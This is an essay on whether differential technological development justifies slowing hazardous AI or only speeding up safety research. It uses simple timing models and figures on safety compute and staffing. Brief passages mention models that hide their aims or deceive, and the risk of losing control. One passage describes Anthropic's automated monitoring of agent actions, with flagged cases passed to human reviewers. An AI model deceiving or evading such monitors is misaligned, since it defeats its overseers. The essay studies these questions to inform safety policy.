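# Does differential technological development justify slowing hazardous AI, or only speeding up safety?

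## What the principle says and how its wording has changed

Differential technological development is a strategy for influencing the order in which technologies arrive. A society that follows it tries to delay dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them, so that the protection arrives before the danger, or at least soon after it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed and named the strategy in *Existential Risks* in 2002. An existential risk is a threat that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential.

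Biotechnology is a clear example. Some research makes it easier to build a virus for use as a weapon, and other research yields vaccines that would reduce the harm from such an attack. If the weapon comes first, people live under threat for some years without a vaccine. A government can shorten that period by funding vaccine research, which is the speeding half of the principle, by obstructing work on weapons agents, which is the slowing half, or by doing both.

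In artificial intelligence, the corresponding division falls within a single field. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, for instance by training larger models or finding better algorithms. Safety research makes AI systems less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend), interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a trained model) and testing for dangerous behaviour. Under both halves of the principle, a developer might delay training a stronger model until researchers had a dependable test for whether such a model hides its aims, while a government funded more people to develop the test.

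Many people who accept differential technological development want to add safety researchers but not to delay hazardous AI models. Whether they can accept the first without the second depends partly on facts about AI and partly on what the principle says, and its wording has varied.

### Bostrom's passage of 2002

Bostrom gave the idea only a few paragraphs. He first conceded that people will probably develop any feasible technology that promises large profits, because bans can be evaded. But he wrote that people can still affect the rate at which various technologies develop and "potentially the sequence" in which they appear. The word "potentially" makes sense because changing the rate may not change the sequence. If a weapon is two years away and its antidote is thirty, modestly slowing the weapon or speeding up the antidote will narrow the gap, but the weapon will still arrive first.

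He also cautioned, in brackets, that the extent of this power depends on who "we" are. This caution matters for everything that follows. On its own, a charitable foundation can pay for a vaccine but cannot keep the world's laboratories from studying a pathogen. A coalition of states might be able to prevent much of that research.

The instruction that follows is to try to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", especially beneficial technologies that lessen the hazards of others. The two actions are joined by "and", so neither is conditional on the other. The slowing applies to research as well as use, though the word "implementation" might suggest use alone. In his biological example, Bostrom wanted to delay both the development and the spread of warfare agents "as much as possible". The protective technologies he listed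 were vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics.

Bostrom thought that protection would not arrive in time by itself. Earlier in the paper he described how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a mousepox strain that killed every unprotected mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. He was even more worried about nanotechnology, which would build machines atom by atom. He thought a self-replicating machine that could destroy the biosphere would be considerably easier to make than a worldwide defence against it, so he expected a period of vulnerability between the two. He wanted defences in place before many independent powers could acquire the offensive technology.

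Bostrom offered the principle as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole. He counted a permanent halt in technological progress ("technological arrest") as an existential disaster, and argued that without technology humanity would have no chance of avoiding existential risks. Changing the speed of all technologies equally would not serve the strategy's purpose either. An introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Differential technological development*, reproduces an argument by the researcher Paul Christiano about speeding everything up. Christiano wrote that replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would have made that century much more pleasant to live through, but in the long run the same things would happen a hundred years sooner. The same reasoning applies to slowing everything down, since if every technology arrives ten years later, the gap between the virus and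 its vaccine stays the same.

The section of the paper just before the famous passage shows how far Bostrom would take selective slowing. He imagined that a leading laboratory had built an assembler, a machine able to construct a large range of objects to atomic precision, at a time when dangerous replicators were much easier to make than defences. He argued that states should then limit the uses of assemblers, temporarily but effectively, until they had deployed reliable countermeasures. They should monitor compliance and, if persuasion failed, use force against countries that refused to join. This is an extreme case, and he presented it as one, but his willingness to consider a pre-emptive strike to hold a technology back shows that his support for slowing was more than a rhetorical addition to his support for funding defences.

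Bostrom's paper listed badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might go extinct. He defined superintelligence as an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. Yet when he applied his principle, he named superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting". He argued that humanity will have to face its dangers at some point whatever happens, so postponing it does not remove them. Getting it early would reduce other dangers, because a superintelligence could advise on policy and could shorten the vulnerable period between destructive nanotechnology and the defences against it, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was that if it mattered that superintelligence come from uploading human minds into computers rather than from artificial intelligence, nanotechnology would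 help greatly and might reasonably come first.

Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, went through this passage line by line and found the argument far from obvious. If superintelligence helps attackers more than defenders, he objected, it makes the nanotechnology problem worse. He suspected that few people today would count work on superintelligence as an application of the principle, and wondered whether the classification simply follows whichever danger people happen to be discussing, which around 2002 was nanotechnology. (Nielsen did not think Bostrom's idea absurd, though. He was coming to find it at least plausible that using superintelligence for protective ends may prove essential.)

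So the founding text does not classify AI as a technology to slow. Read literally, its list is a reason to fund AI development. Anyone who uses the principle to argue for slowing AI must add the premise that advancing AI capabilities at the present pace adds more risk than it removes. That premise may well be right, but people dispute which technologies are dangerous, and the principle cannot settle that dispute.

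### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom returned to the principle in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he set it against an objection. If a policymaker wants to cut funding for a field because of what it might eventually lead to, scientists will protest that the cut is futile. They will argue that if a technology is feasible, someone will develop it, and that the more powerful it promises to be, the more certain its development is.

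Bostrom stated the idea behind this protest precisely and called it the technological completion conjecture. In the version quoted in *Differential technological development*, the conjecture is that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

The conjecture concerns capabilities rather than particular devices. Anders Sandberg's 2024 book chapter, *Differential Technology Development*, points out that it cannot strictly cover everything doable. Time and resources are finite, and the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of their parts, so some fairly simple machines will never exist. The question is whether an advanced civilization could get a significant capability if it wanted to, and for a dangerous capability, it may be enough that one person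 or a small group wants it. Sandberg's examples show how long this can take. Leonardo da Vinci sketched flight by airscrew a few centuries before helicopters flew, and Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, but nobody built most of it until 1991.

Those gaps are why the conjecture does not make control futile. It includes no dates for when technologies will arrive. Bostrom answered the scientists that even if a technology is bound to come, it matters when it comes, who develops it and in what context, and that turning "funding spigots on or off" can change all of these. From this he derived a principle that policymakers should attend to the relative speed of different technologies. A society could fully accept the conjecture and still develop the vaccine first and the virus thirty years later. But if the conjecture holds, it could not expect to avoid the virus forever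 while research continues.

Bostrom also observed that scientists almost never raise the futility objection against an increase in their own funding, although by the same reasoning the extra money is wasted if foreign laboratories will do the work regardless. He suspected self-serving bias but also offered a more respectable explanation. A technology may bring a small benefit *B* to its inventors and their country, and a larger total harm *H* to everybody. People who believe that *H* will happen whatever they do may decide, even if they are largely altruistic, that they might as well collect *B*. The weak point is the assumption that *H* is fixed. If joining in brings the harm forward to a date before the protection is ready, the decision does change the outcome, and Bostrom's remark about timing applies to the inventors as much as to the policymaker.

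Sandberg also concluded that the conjecture gives people a reason to try to make it false. Some possible technologies may be able to end civilization, and if continued research will eventually produce all of them, people have good reason to coordinate to prevent that. The conjecture is usually used to argue against restraint, but it can therefore also support restraint, though Sandberg was not hopeful that coordination would succeed.

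### How later authors changed the two instructions

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rewrote the principle as a pair of commands, a form he used again in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), a paper on technologies that could devastate civilization by default. The first is to "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies", especially those that raise existential risk. The second is to accelerate beneficial technologies, especially those that reduce existential risks from nature or from other technologies. He dropped the words "trying to" and replaced "implementation" with "development", which shifts the slowing from use to research. The definition now includes natural hazards, so a system for deflecting asteroids qualifies just as a vaccine against a weapon does. In at least one case, the 2019 paper went beyond delay. As Nielsen noted, Bostrom advised against developing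 forms of geoengineering that would let random individuals drastically alter the climate.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had meanwhile broadened the idea in "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012). An intelligence explosion is a rapid advance of AI to superintelligence, and they thought a good outcome would require first solving problems in decision theory and the theory of value. Because solutions to such problems are not technologies in the ordinary sense, they proposed "differential intellectual progress", which puts intellectual progress that lowers risk ahead of intellectual progress that raises it. They treated Bostrom's strategy as a special case. In a passage quoted in a guide to these terms by Convergence Analysis, a group that writes about existential risk, they argued that progress on AI safety should outpace progress on AI capability, so that developers have safe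 superhuman systems before they have superhuman systems of just any kind.

In 2002 Bostrom treated superintelligence as a single item and put it with the technologies to promote. Muehlhauser and Salamon divided AI into two streams of work and ranked them, which is how people now usually apply the principle to AI. They also changed the verbs. "Prioritize" and "outpace" compare two speeds. One stream can outpace the other by speeding up or because the other slows down, and it is unclear from their wording which they had in mind.

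Brian Tomasik's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, built on the same definition but widened the idea further. Tomasik thought that technology in general tends to raise risk, with exceptions, and tentatively suggested advancing the social sciences and a cosmopolitan outlook relative to it. Nearly all technology could then count as dangerous, a broader category than the one Bostrom started with.

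Toby Ord endorsed the strategy in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk, in a sentence that does not call for slowing any technology. He wrote that preventing a risky technology may be too difficult, but that people might still lower existential risk by making protective technologies advance faster "relative to dangerous ones". Everyday usage has changed in the same way. Nielsen reported that people often shorten Bostrom's definitions to something like working on defensive technologies in preference to offensive ones. This version only advises people on what to work on, so they can follow it fully without obstructing any technology.

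*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) restored the slowing half of the principle, in stronger language, and brought the concept into the academic literature on responsible innovation. It defined the concept by its mechanism: technologies interact, and people can use those interactions to lower risk by changing the technologies' relative timing. In a separate summary, Sandbrink and colleagues distinguished risky technologies from three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies modify the risky technology, as carbon capture modifies a power plant. Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing the risky technology, and substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk, as clean energy does in place of fossil fuels. Substitutes somewhat blur the line between speeding up safety and slowing hazards, because a good enough substitute also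 takes customers and money away from the dangerous technology.

The abstract of *Differential technology development* (2022) proposed that it may be beneficial to "delay" risk-increasing technologies. By the December 2023 revision, Sandbrink and colleagues had changed this to "delay or halt". *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the peer-reviewed version, kept the stronger phrase but renamed the idea. Their claims for the approach became more modest over the same period. The first abstract called it a principle, but by 2023 they called it "one lens" for generating policy options, which policymakers would then have to weigh on wider grounds.

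Sandberg, a co-author, kept their definition in his own chapter, including the aim of delaying technologies that raise risk. He then focused on what he called the "positive" approaches. He granted that "negative" ones can be important, but thought that speeding up protection deserves more investigation, given the limits of control. His subtitle, "Speeding up to slow down disasters?", applies "slow down" to disasters rather than to technology.

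| Version | Instruction on dangerous technology | Instruction on protective technology | Reason offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Retard its implementation | Accelerate its implementation | Bans leak, but people can affect the rate of development and perhaps the sequence |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012 | Give it lower priority | Give it higher priority, so that safety outpaces capability | Some problems need solving before the first superhuman AI |
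| Bostrom, 2014 and 2019 | Retard its development | Accelerate its development | Even if a technology is bound to come, its timing, makers and context matter |
| Ord, 2020 | None stated | Speed it up relative to the dangerous kind | Preventing a risky technology may be too difficult |
| Sandbrink and colleagues, 2022 | Delay it (from 2023, "delay or halt") | Preferentially advance it | Technologies interact, so relative timing changes the risk |
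| Sandberg, 2024 | Delay it, though he studies other means | Preferentially advance it | Attempts at control have a mixed record, and one willing funder can start a protective project |

### Three readings

The principle can be read as a double duty, so that people who speed up protection but do nothing to slow the danger have done half of what it requires. Bostrom's wording favours this reading. In 2002 and again in 2019 he gave two instructions joined by "and", and his treatment of biological weapons and of assemblers shows that he was serious about the instruction to slow. But the wording does not establish that every actor owes both halves, because Bostrom addresses a "we" whose powers he deliberately left open. A foundation that can only make grants does not break the principle by only making grants. If it argued that nobody should slow anything, that would be harder to square with Bostrom's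 wording.

On another reading, the goal is to improve the order in which technologies arrive, and slowing and speeding are two ways to do that. Most of the later wordings fit this reading best. It is what "relative speed" means in *Superintelligence* and what "outpace" means in Muehlhauser and Salamon. Sandbrink and his co-authors explicitly define the approach by relative timing, and only then add that delaying some technologies and advancing others may be beneficial. Even the 2002 passage describes a "desirable sequence" for nanotechnology, which suggests that Bostrom wanted the two instructions for the sake of the order. If this reading is right, the principle doesn't require slowing a technology merely because it is dangerous. Slowing it is justified only if that improves the order without sacrificing too much. Convergence Analysis gave a useful test case, a technology that carries an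 incredibly slight risk and would greatly improve the lives of people now living. Delaying it would count as differential progress, since it lowers risk, but could still be bad.

The remaining possibility is that only speeding up safety is practicable, so the principle's call for slowing has no practical effect. Ord's sentence is the closest to this view, and Convergence Analysis tentatively preferred advancing protection to shutting things down. But Ord said only that it may be too difficult to *prevent* a risky technology, not that nobody can *delay* one. Bostrom started from nearly the same premise about prevention and concluded that people should retard dangerous technologies because they can still affect the rate of development. Sandberg was interested in speeding up safety, but he also called the other approaches potentially important.

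The texts support the reading that slowing hazardous technologies and speeding up protective ones are both means to a better order of development. Bostrom's wording adds a presumption in favor of using both where possible. The texts do not support the claim that only speeding up is practicable, either as the principle's definition or as a consequence of it. That claim might still be true of AI, but it would need evidence about who builds AI, how well anyone could restrain them, and what would be lost by delaying it.

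## How slowing a danger and speeding a protection change the order of arrival

If slowing a danger and speeding a protection serve the same end, it should be possible to work out how much of one is worth how much of the other. An example with only two dates gives much of the answer.

Suppose that, at the present pace of work, a dangerous technology will arrive in 5 years and the protection against it in 8. That leaves an exposure gap of 3 years, when people face the danger without the protection. Suppose also that each technology needs a fixed amount of work, so that doubling the pace halves the wait, and that progress on one doesn't affect progress on the other.

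A government can make the two technologies arrive together by funding protective work until it goes 1.6 times as fast, which cuts the protection's arrival time from 8 years to 5 (8 ÷ 1.6 = 5). It can also do so by slowing the dangerous work to 0.625 of its present speed, which delays the danger's arrival from 5 years to 8 (5 ÷ 0.625 = 8). Both policies have the same effect on the relative rate, which is the speed of protective progress divided by the speed of dangerous progress. If both speeds count as 1 today, the relative rate rises to 1.6 under either policy (1.6 ÷ 1 or 1 ÷ 0.625).

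A government can also do both. If it slows the danger to 0.8 times its original speed and speeds up protection to 1.28 times its original speed, the relative rate is again 1.6 and both technologies arrive after six years and three months.

For anyone who cares only about the order of arrival, speeding the protection and slowing the danger are interchangeable here. But speeding the protection closes the gap in year 5, while slowing the danger closes it in year 8. Slowing the danger therefore means three more years without whatever good the dangerous technology might do, during which other dangers also build up.

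### Order, gap and relative rate

The equivalence is also exact only when the policy is just strong enough to close the gap. A weaker policy might improve the relative rate by a factor of 1.25. If it speeds up protection, protection arrives after 6.4 years and the gap is 1.4 years. If it slows the danger, the danger arrives after 6.25 years and the gap is 1.75 years, so speeding up protection does better. When the policy is stronger than necessary, slowing the danger does better. Doubling the speed of protection makes it arrive one year before the danger, while halving the speed of the danger makes protection arrive two years before it.

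Halving the speed at which a danger develops has the same result as doubling the speed of protection and then slowing both by half. The first step can change which arrives first. The second doubles the time between the two arrivals, which is bad if the danger arrives first and good if the protection does.

People sometimes propose the second step, slowing all technology, as a policy by itself. If all technology moves at half speed, the danger arrives in 10 years and the protection in 16. The order and the relative rate stay the same, but the exposure gap doubles from 3 years to 6. If the protection were instead due in 5 years and the danger in 8, the same slowdown would increase the protection's lead from 3 years to 6. Whether slowing everything helps therefore depends on which technology was going to come first.

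Slowing all research widens the gap between a virus and its vaccine, but postponing all research doesn't change it. Working at half speed adds more years to the later date than to the earlier one. A two-year halt adds two years to both dates, giving 7 and 10, so the gap is still 3 years. The same is true in the earlier example, where every technology arrives ten years later. Halting only the dangerous work for 3 years closes the gap in year 8, as would permanently cutting its speed to 0.625 of the original.

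| Change from today's pace | Danger arrives (years) | Protection arrives (years) | Exposure gap (years) | Relative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Protection 1.6 times as fast | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Danger at 0.625 of its speed | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Protection 1.25 times as fast | 5 | 6.4 | 1.4 | 1.25 |
| Danger at 0.8 of its speed | 6.25 | 8 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Both at half speed | 10 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
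| Two-year halt to both | 7 | 10 | 3 | 1 after the halt |
| Danger 2 times as fast, protection 1.8 times | 2.5 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

In the last row, a burst of progress speeds up both technologies but favours the danger. The relative rate gets worse, yet the gap shrinks from 3 years to less than 2 because everything happens sooner. A policymaker would therefore call the burst a setback if they looked only at the relative rate, but an improvement if they looked only at the gap.

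Relative rate, order and length of gap are therefore three different targets, and versions of the principle differ in which one they address. Bostrom's "desirable sequence" is about order, while his fear of a vulnerable period between destructive nanotechnology and the defences against it is about the length of the gap. Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted safety to outpace capability, which is about relative rate.

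Which target matters most depends on the danger. If the first use of a weapon would end civilization, and somebody will use it on the day it exists, only the order of arrival matters, and a gap of 6 years is no worse than a gap of 3. If the weapon might be used in any given year but probably won't be, the length of the gap matters a great deal. In both cases, the relative rate matters only because it affects the order and the gap. In the example, protection comes first if the relative rate exceeds 1.6 and second otherwise.

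### A stock of safety knowledge

AI does not fit the two-date example very well, because there may be no day on which researchers finish the protection. They will know more or less about how to make AI safe when a dangerous system arrives, and the more they know, the better the chances. A model of this needs a stock that grows, and the simplest one is

*K* = *r* × *T*

where *K* is the safety knowledge that people gain before the dangerous system arrives, *r* is the rate at which they gain it, and *T* is the time remaining. If researchers produce 100 useful results a year and have 5 years, they will have 500 new results. Working 10 percent faster gives them 550. So does having 10 percent more time, or five and a half years. In this model a given percentage of speed is always worth the same percentage of time.

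The remaining time depends on the speed of capability research. If the dangerous system needs an amount of capability work *D*, and researchers do that work at speed *c*, then *T* is *D* divided by *c*, and

*K* = *D* × (*r* / *c*)

The fraction in brackets compares the speed of safety research with the speed of capability research, so it is the relative rate. The rate was only a lever in the two-date example, but here it fixes the result. Halving the speed of both kinds of research doubles the time and halves the yearly output, so people know exactly as much when the dangerous system arrives as they would have known otherwise. (One small asymmetry comes from the arithmetic of percentages. To get 10 percent more time, one has to slow capability research by about 9 percent, because 1 divided by 1.1 is 0.909.)

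McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, put tentative numbers on a model of this kind. He guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take about 50 years. On those numbers, a two-year delay would lower the risk by two percentage points, as would a 10 percent speed-up of alignment research sustained for twenty years. McAleese called the estimates very uncertain and was content to be right within a factor of ten, so they are more useful for showing how delay compares with faster research than for judging how large the danger is.

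He also had to guess that progress would be roughly linear. He listed several reasons it might not be: researchers may use up the easy discoveries first, the number of researchers is likely to rise, and alignment work may become more relevant as the first superintelligence gets closer, because people will be surer which techniques will be used to build it. He supposed that these effects would roughly cancel out.

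If some years are worth more than others, 10 percent more time is not worth the same as 10 percent more speed. Suppose the field produces 100 results this year and 20 percent more in each following year. Over five years it produces about 744. Making everyone 10 percent faster adds about 74. Adding 10 percent more time, or half a year at the end, adds about 124, because by then the field produces two and a half times as much per year as it did at the start. In a growing field, an extension is therefore worth more than an equal percentage of speed. The exception is when early recruits train later ones, because speeding up the field now also raises its output in every later year.

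McAleese's point about relevance has a similar effect, and it bears on both whether and when to slow down. If researchers learn most from systems that closely resemble the dangerous one, they gain more from six extra months just before it arrives than from six a decade earlier, when they might be studying the wrong kind of model. In the two-date example, the timing of the delay made no difference.

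### When extra effort yields less

People often say that research has diminishing returns, and they can mean two different things by it.

Diminishing returns may mean exhaustion, where the easy discoveries come first and each further one takes more work. Exhaustion lowers the value of additional safety research, whether it comes from more researchers or more years. It therefore makes both slowing hazardous AI and speeding up safety less valuable, without making either better than the other.

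Or they may mean crowding, where twice as many researchers in the same year produce less than twice as much because they duplicate one another's work or wait for the same equipment. McAleese also noted that a larger field might be less productive per person. Crowding makes it harder to speed up research by adding people, but it doesn't reduce the value of extra time, because a team of the same size is no more crowded when it works twice as long. If output grows with the square root of effort, a 10 percent speed-up takes 21 percent more effort.

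In the extreme case, some steps take a fixed time however much anyone spends. If 6 of the 8 years until the protection arrives in the earlier example are trials that have to run their course, unlimited money could shorten the other 2 years to almost nothing, and the protection would still arrive a year after the danger. Only slowing the danger can close that remaining gap, but a fairly mild slowdown, to about 0.83 of the danger's present speed, would then be enough.

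But capability research suffers from crowding too, which makes slowing it less effective. If a laboratory's researchers partly duplicate one another's work, cutting their resources by a tenth slows them by less than a tenth. If both kinds of research follow the same square-root rule, slowing and speeding are symmetric again. Making capability research take 10 percent longer requires a 17 percent cut in effort, and making safety research 10 percent faster requires a 21 percent increase. Both raise the ratio of safety effort to capability effort by the same proportion.

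In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) modelled a single AI laboratory where capability and safety research both have diminishing returns, but to different degrees. The laboratory gives 50 percent of its compute (the processing power of its chips) to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to paying customers. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outdoes the best human experts. The pace depends on the square root of the compute in capability research, so halving that compute cuts the pace to 0.71 of what it was. Half of what the laboratory learns about safety, for instance by studying models already in use, needs no dedicated compute. The other half depends on the square root of safety compute, so doubling that compute raises total learning by only about a fifth.

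Gan found that slowing the laboratory to 0.71 of its pace lengthens the 18 months to 22.1, an increase of 23 percent. The drop in pace alone would add 41 percent, for a total of about 25 and a half months, but in the model the laboratory's compute doubles every six months, so a slowed laboratory has more chips when it reaches the later stages. Anyone who proposes to slow a fast-growing industry by restricting a *share* of its resources faces the same problem.

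Knowledge in Gan's baseline builds up steadily, so these figures can be compared directly. Halving capability compute leaves the laboratory with about 23 percent more safety knowledge at the end of the period, while doubling safety compute, with capability research unchanged, leaves it with about 21 percent more. But halving capability compute takes 25 percent of the laboratory's compute away from capability research and delays the finish by four months, whereas doubling safety compute requires 5 percent of its compute and causes no delay.

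This result depends heavily on the assumed share of safety learning that needs no dedicated compute. If all safety learning came without it, adding safety compute would achieve nothing and only time would help. If all safety learning required it, doubling safety compute would raise learning by 41 percent and clearly beat halving capability research. Gan assumed an even split and did not measure it, and how much a laboratory learns just by watching its models in use is an open empirical question.

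### Which side is cheaper to move

In Gan's model, doubling the safety effort takes much less compute than halving the capability effort, because the safety effort is so much smaller. People who favour speeding up safety often argue from this difference. An extra nine million dollars would greatly help a field that has one million, whereas adding or removing the same sum would barely affect a field that has ten billion. They conclude that anyone with a fixed budget should spend it on safety research and leave capability research alone.

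One reply in discussions among effective altruists is that the size of the capability field is a reason to slow it. Suppose the same effort could either speed up AI safety research by 1,000 percent or, by spreading norms of caution, slow general AI research by 1 percent. General AI research is so large that the 1 percent might matter more. In dollars, the choice would be roughly between raising safety spending from $1 million to $10 million and cutting general AI spending from $10 billion to $9.9 billion.

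In the stock model, the reply fails by a wide margin. A speed-up of 1,000 percent makes safety research eleven times as fast, so people know eleven times as much when the dangerous system arrives. A 1 percent slowdown gives them 1 percent more time, and so 1 percent more knowledge. The reply also fails if crowding reduces the returns to effort, because under the square-root rule eleven times the effort still more than triples the output. The two options would be equal only if eleven times the effort produced barely 1 percent more knowledge, which would mean that extra effort added almost nothing to safety research.

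Thresholds don't support the reply either. If the protection were going to arrive just after the danger, a 1 percent slowdown of the danger could be decisive, but then a 1 percent speed-up of the protection would be too, and a thousand percent speed-up would be far more than enough.

The reply can succeed if absolute amounts matter, as they sometimes do. Suppose laboratories release 10,000 AI systems a year, each needs its own inspection, and inspectors can manage only one. Eleven times as many inspections would leave 9,989 systems unchecked, while releasing 1 percent fewer systems would leave 9,899. The harm here depends on the number of systems minus the number of inspections, so a small percentage cut in the larger number can reduce it more than a large percentage increase in the smaller one.

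The dispute therefore depends on whether protective work is reusable. Once someone has found a method for detecting deception in AI models, any laboratory can apply it to every model it has, and doubling the number of models doesn't halve the method's value. Proportions are the right measure for such work. Absolute amounts are the right measure for inspecting systems or investigating incidents, because that work protects one system at a time.

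AI safety includes both kinds of protection, and Anthropic's published information about its own agents gives some idea of the mixture. According to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the company, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform in August 2026, and it screened every action before an agent carried it out. Although this means checking cases one at a time, with more than a billion decisions a month, software does the screening. A second monitoring system passed only about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. People can reuse the work of designing a good monitor, and the part that grows with every additional agent is largely computation. This favours thinking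 in proportions, at least while the monitors work. If they miss things and people have to read the transcripts themselves, the inspection example becomes much more realistic.

#### The comparison with present figures

The 1,000 percent argument also assumes that the safety field is one ten-thousandth the size of general AI research. That is no longer true at the leading companies.

*Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a 2026 opinion column in Mint, gives a rough count of safety staff. The columnist asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai to search professional profiles, company websites and news articles for people who work on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Glass.ai found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or a little over 3 percent. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the numbers were too low, but none would supply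 better ones. The count also compares safety and capability staff only loosely, since many of the remaining employees sell products or run offices and do no capability research.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI laboratories publish how they allocate their compute, and included figures for the company itself. Soni reported that about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week of July 2026 went to safety. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12 percent. Anthropic called these numbers conservative because it had classified work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally. Business Today added the company's caveat that compute is an imperfect measure of safety effort, since some safety research relies more on people than on chips. One week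 at one company, by its own classification, is weak evidence, and Anthropic presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, so its rivals may well devote less.

Even so, 6 percent against 94 is a ratio of about 1 to 16, and the staff count, taken at face value, gives about 1 to 28. A 1,000 percent increase in safety work would be smaller in absolute terms than a 1 percent cut in capability work only if safety work were less than a thousandth the size of capability work. With 373 people on safety, that would require more than 373,000 on capability. Counting everyone in the world who works on AI might get near that figure, but counting only people at the companies that build the most advanced systems would not, so the reply fails for those companies by either measure.

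The difference in scale is clearer in dollars. Josh You, who tracks the industry's spending for the research institute Epoch AI, put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Gan read Anthropic's accounts as showing that paying customers took at most 27 to 38 percent of compute spending. If all the rest went to research, which overstates it somewhat, research would come to about $25 billion a year, with about $1.5 billion for safety and over $23 billion for capability. Increasing safety compute by 1,000 percent would then cost an additional $15 billion a year, while cutting capability compute by 1 percent would remove about $230 million. These numbers are very rough, but even an error of several times would not make the two amounts equal.

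It is fairer to compare equal sums. The same $230 million that makes up 1 percent of capability compute would increase safety compute by about 16 percent. If percentage changes matter and neither side has diminishing returns, adding a dollar to safety research does about 16 times as much good as removing one from capability research. If absolute amounts matter, the two do the same amount of good.

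Diminishing returns reduce the advantage of speeding safety over slowing capability research, but they don't remove it. With Gan's starting shares, moving one percent of the laboratory's compute from customers to safety adds nearly 5 percent to its final safety knowledge. Moving the same amount from capability research to customers delays the finish by 0.11 months and adds about 0.6 percent, so speeding adds nearly eight times as much as slowing. This advantage comes from the small size of the safety effort, so it shrinks as more people act on the argument and the effort grows. When safety already has about 15 percent of the compute, another one percent adds only about 2 percent to final knowledge, while slowing still adds 0.6 percent, which reduces the advantage to a little over three to one.

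All of this compares dollars of work added with dollars of work removed, but adding a dollar of work may not cost the same as removing one. A foundation that wants more safety research has to pay for all of it, and a second team costs about as much as the first. A legislature can limit capability research by writing and enforcing a rule, without buying the compute it takes out of use. Enforcement may cost little more for ten companies than for two, and the companies and their customers bear most of the loss.

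*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which an AI company spends 66 percent of its compute on capability research without pacing and 20 percent with it. For a company with Anthropic's budget, that would take about $18 billion of compute a year out of capability research, more than any charity could pay a company to give up.

By these ratios, slowing is the better buy for anyone who can remove more than about 16 dollars of capability work for what it costs to add one dollar of safety work, or more than about 8 dollars on Gan's assumptions. A grant-maker almost certainly can't do this, but a government with authority over the main laboratories possibly can. Norms of caution, which the 1 percent argument relied on, might also cost little for their effect, though nobody has shown that they would slow research by even 1 percent.

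A company that does both kinds of research can also move chips from capability research to safety research, which slows the danger and speeds the protection at once. Gan compared this with taking the same chips from customers, starting from the point where safety has nearly 15 percent of the compute. In the model, the hazard is the monthly chance of losing control of AI, added up over the whole period. Taking chips from capability research cut it by 25 percent more than taking them from customers. That figure accounts for the longer time a slowed laboratory spends exposed to its existing models.

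## Why waiting carries risk of its own

Delaying a dangerous technology gives safety researchers more time, but people wait longer for its benefits. Delay can also add risk if something dangerous could happen before the technology arrives. AI laboratories already have models in use, and if one of them could cause a catastrophe, a year of delay is one more year in which it might.

### State risk and step risk

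In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. State risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent there. Step risk comes from moving to a new condition and doesn't depend on how long the move takes. An AI model in use carries state risk, because every month brings new chances for somebody to misuse it or for it to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model carries step risk, because nobody yet knows how it will behave.

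Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compared the risks that build up over time and the risks that come with each advance to the dangers of climbing a mountain. Climbers face cold and thin air every day they spend high up, and they may fall on any stretch they climb. An expedition that takes twice as long spends twice as many days in the cold but climbs the same number of metres. It may still be safer, because the climbers' bodies adjust to the altitude. In AI, safety research is the equivalent of that adjustment.

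Suppose that the AI model now in use carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe per month, that training its successor carries another 5 percent, and that the successor is 10 months away. The risks add up to roughly 15 percent. At half the pace, the wait is 20 months and the total is about 25 percent if neither risk changes. If researchers use the extra months to halve both risks, the total is 12.5 percent and the slowdown is worth it. If they cut both risks by only a tenth, the total is 22.5 percent and the slowdown makes things worse.

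Suppose that a government pays for faster safety research and leaves the pace of development alone. The total risk falls to 7.5 percent if the research halves both risks, and to 13.5 percent if it cuts them by a tenth. Any progress lowers the total because development takes no longer than before. Slowing development adds months of risk, so it helps only if it reduces risk by more than those months add.

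How much added risk a slowdown must offset depends on how dangerous today's models are while they merely stay in use. If they carry almost no state risk, the extra months add very little danger, and slowing hazardous AI is again nearly interchangeable with speeding up safety.

### Total risk and the speed of progress

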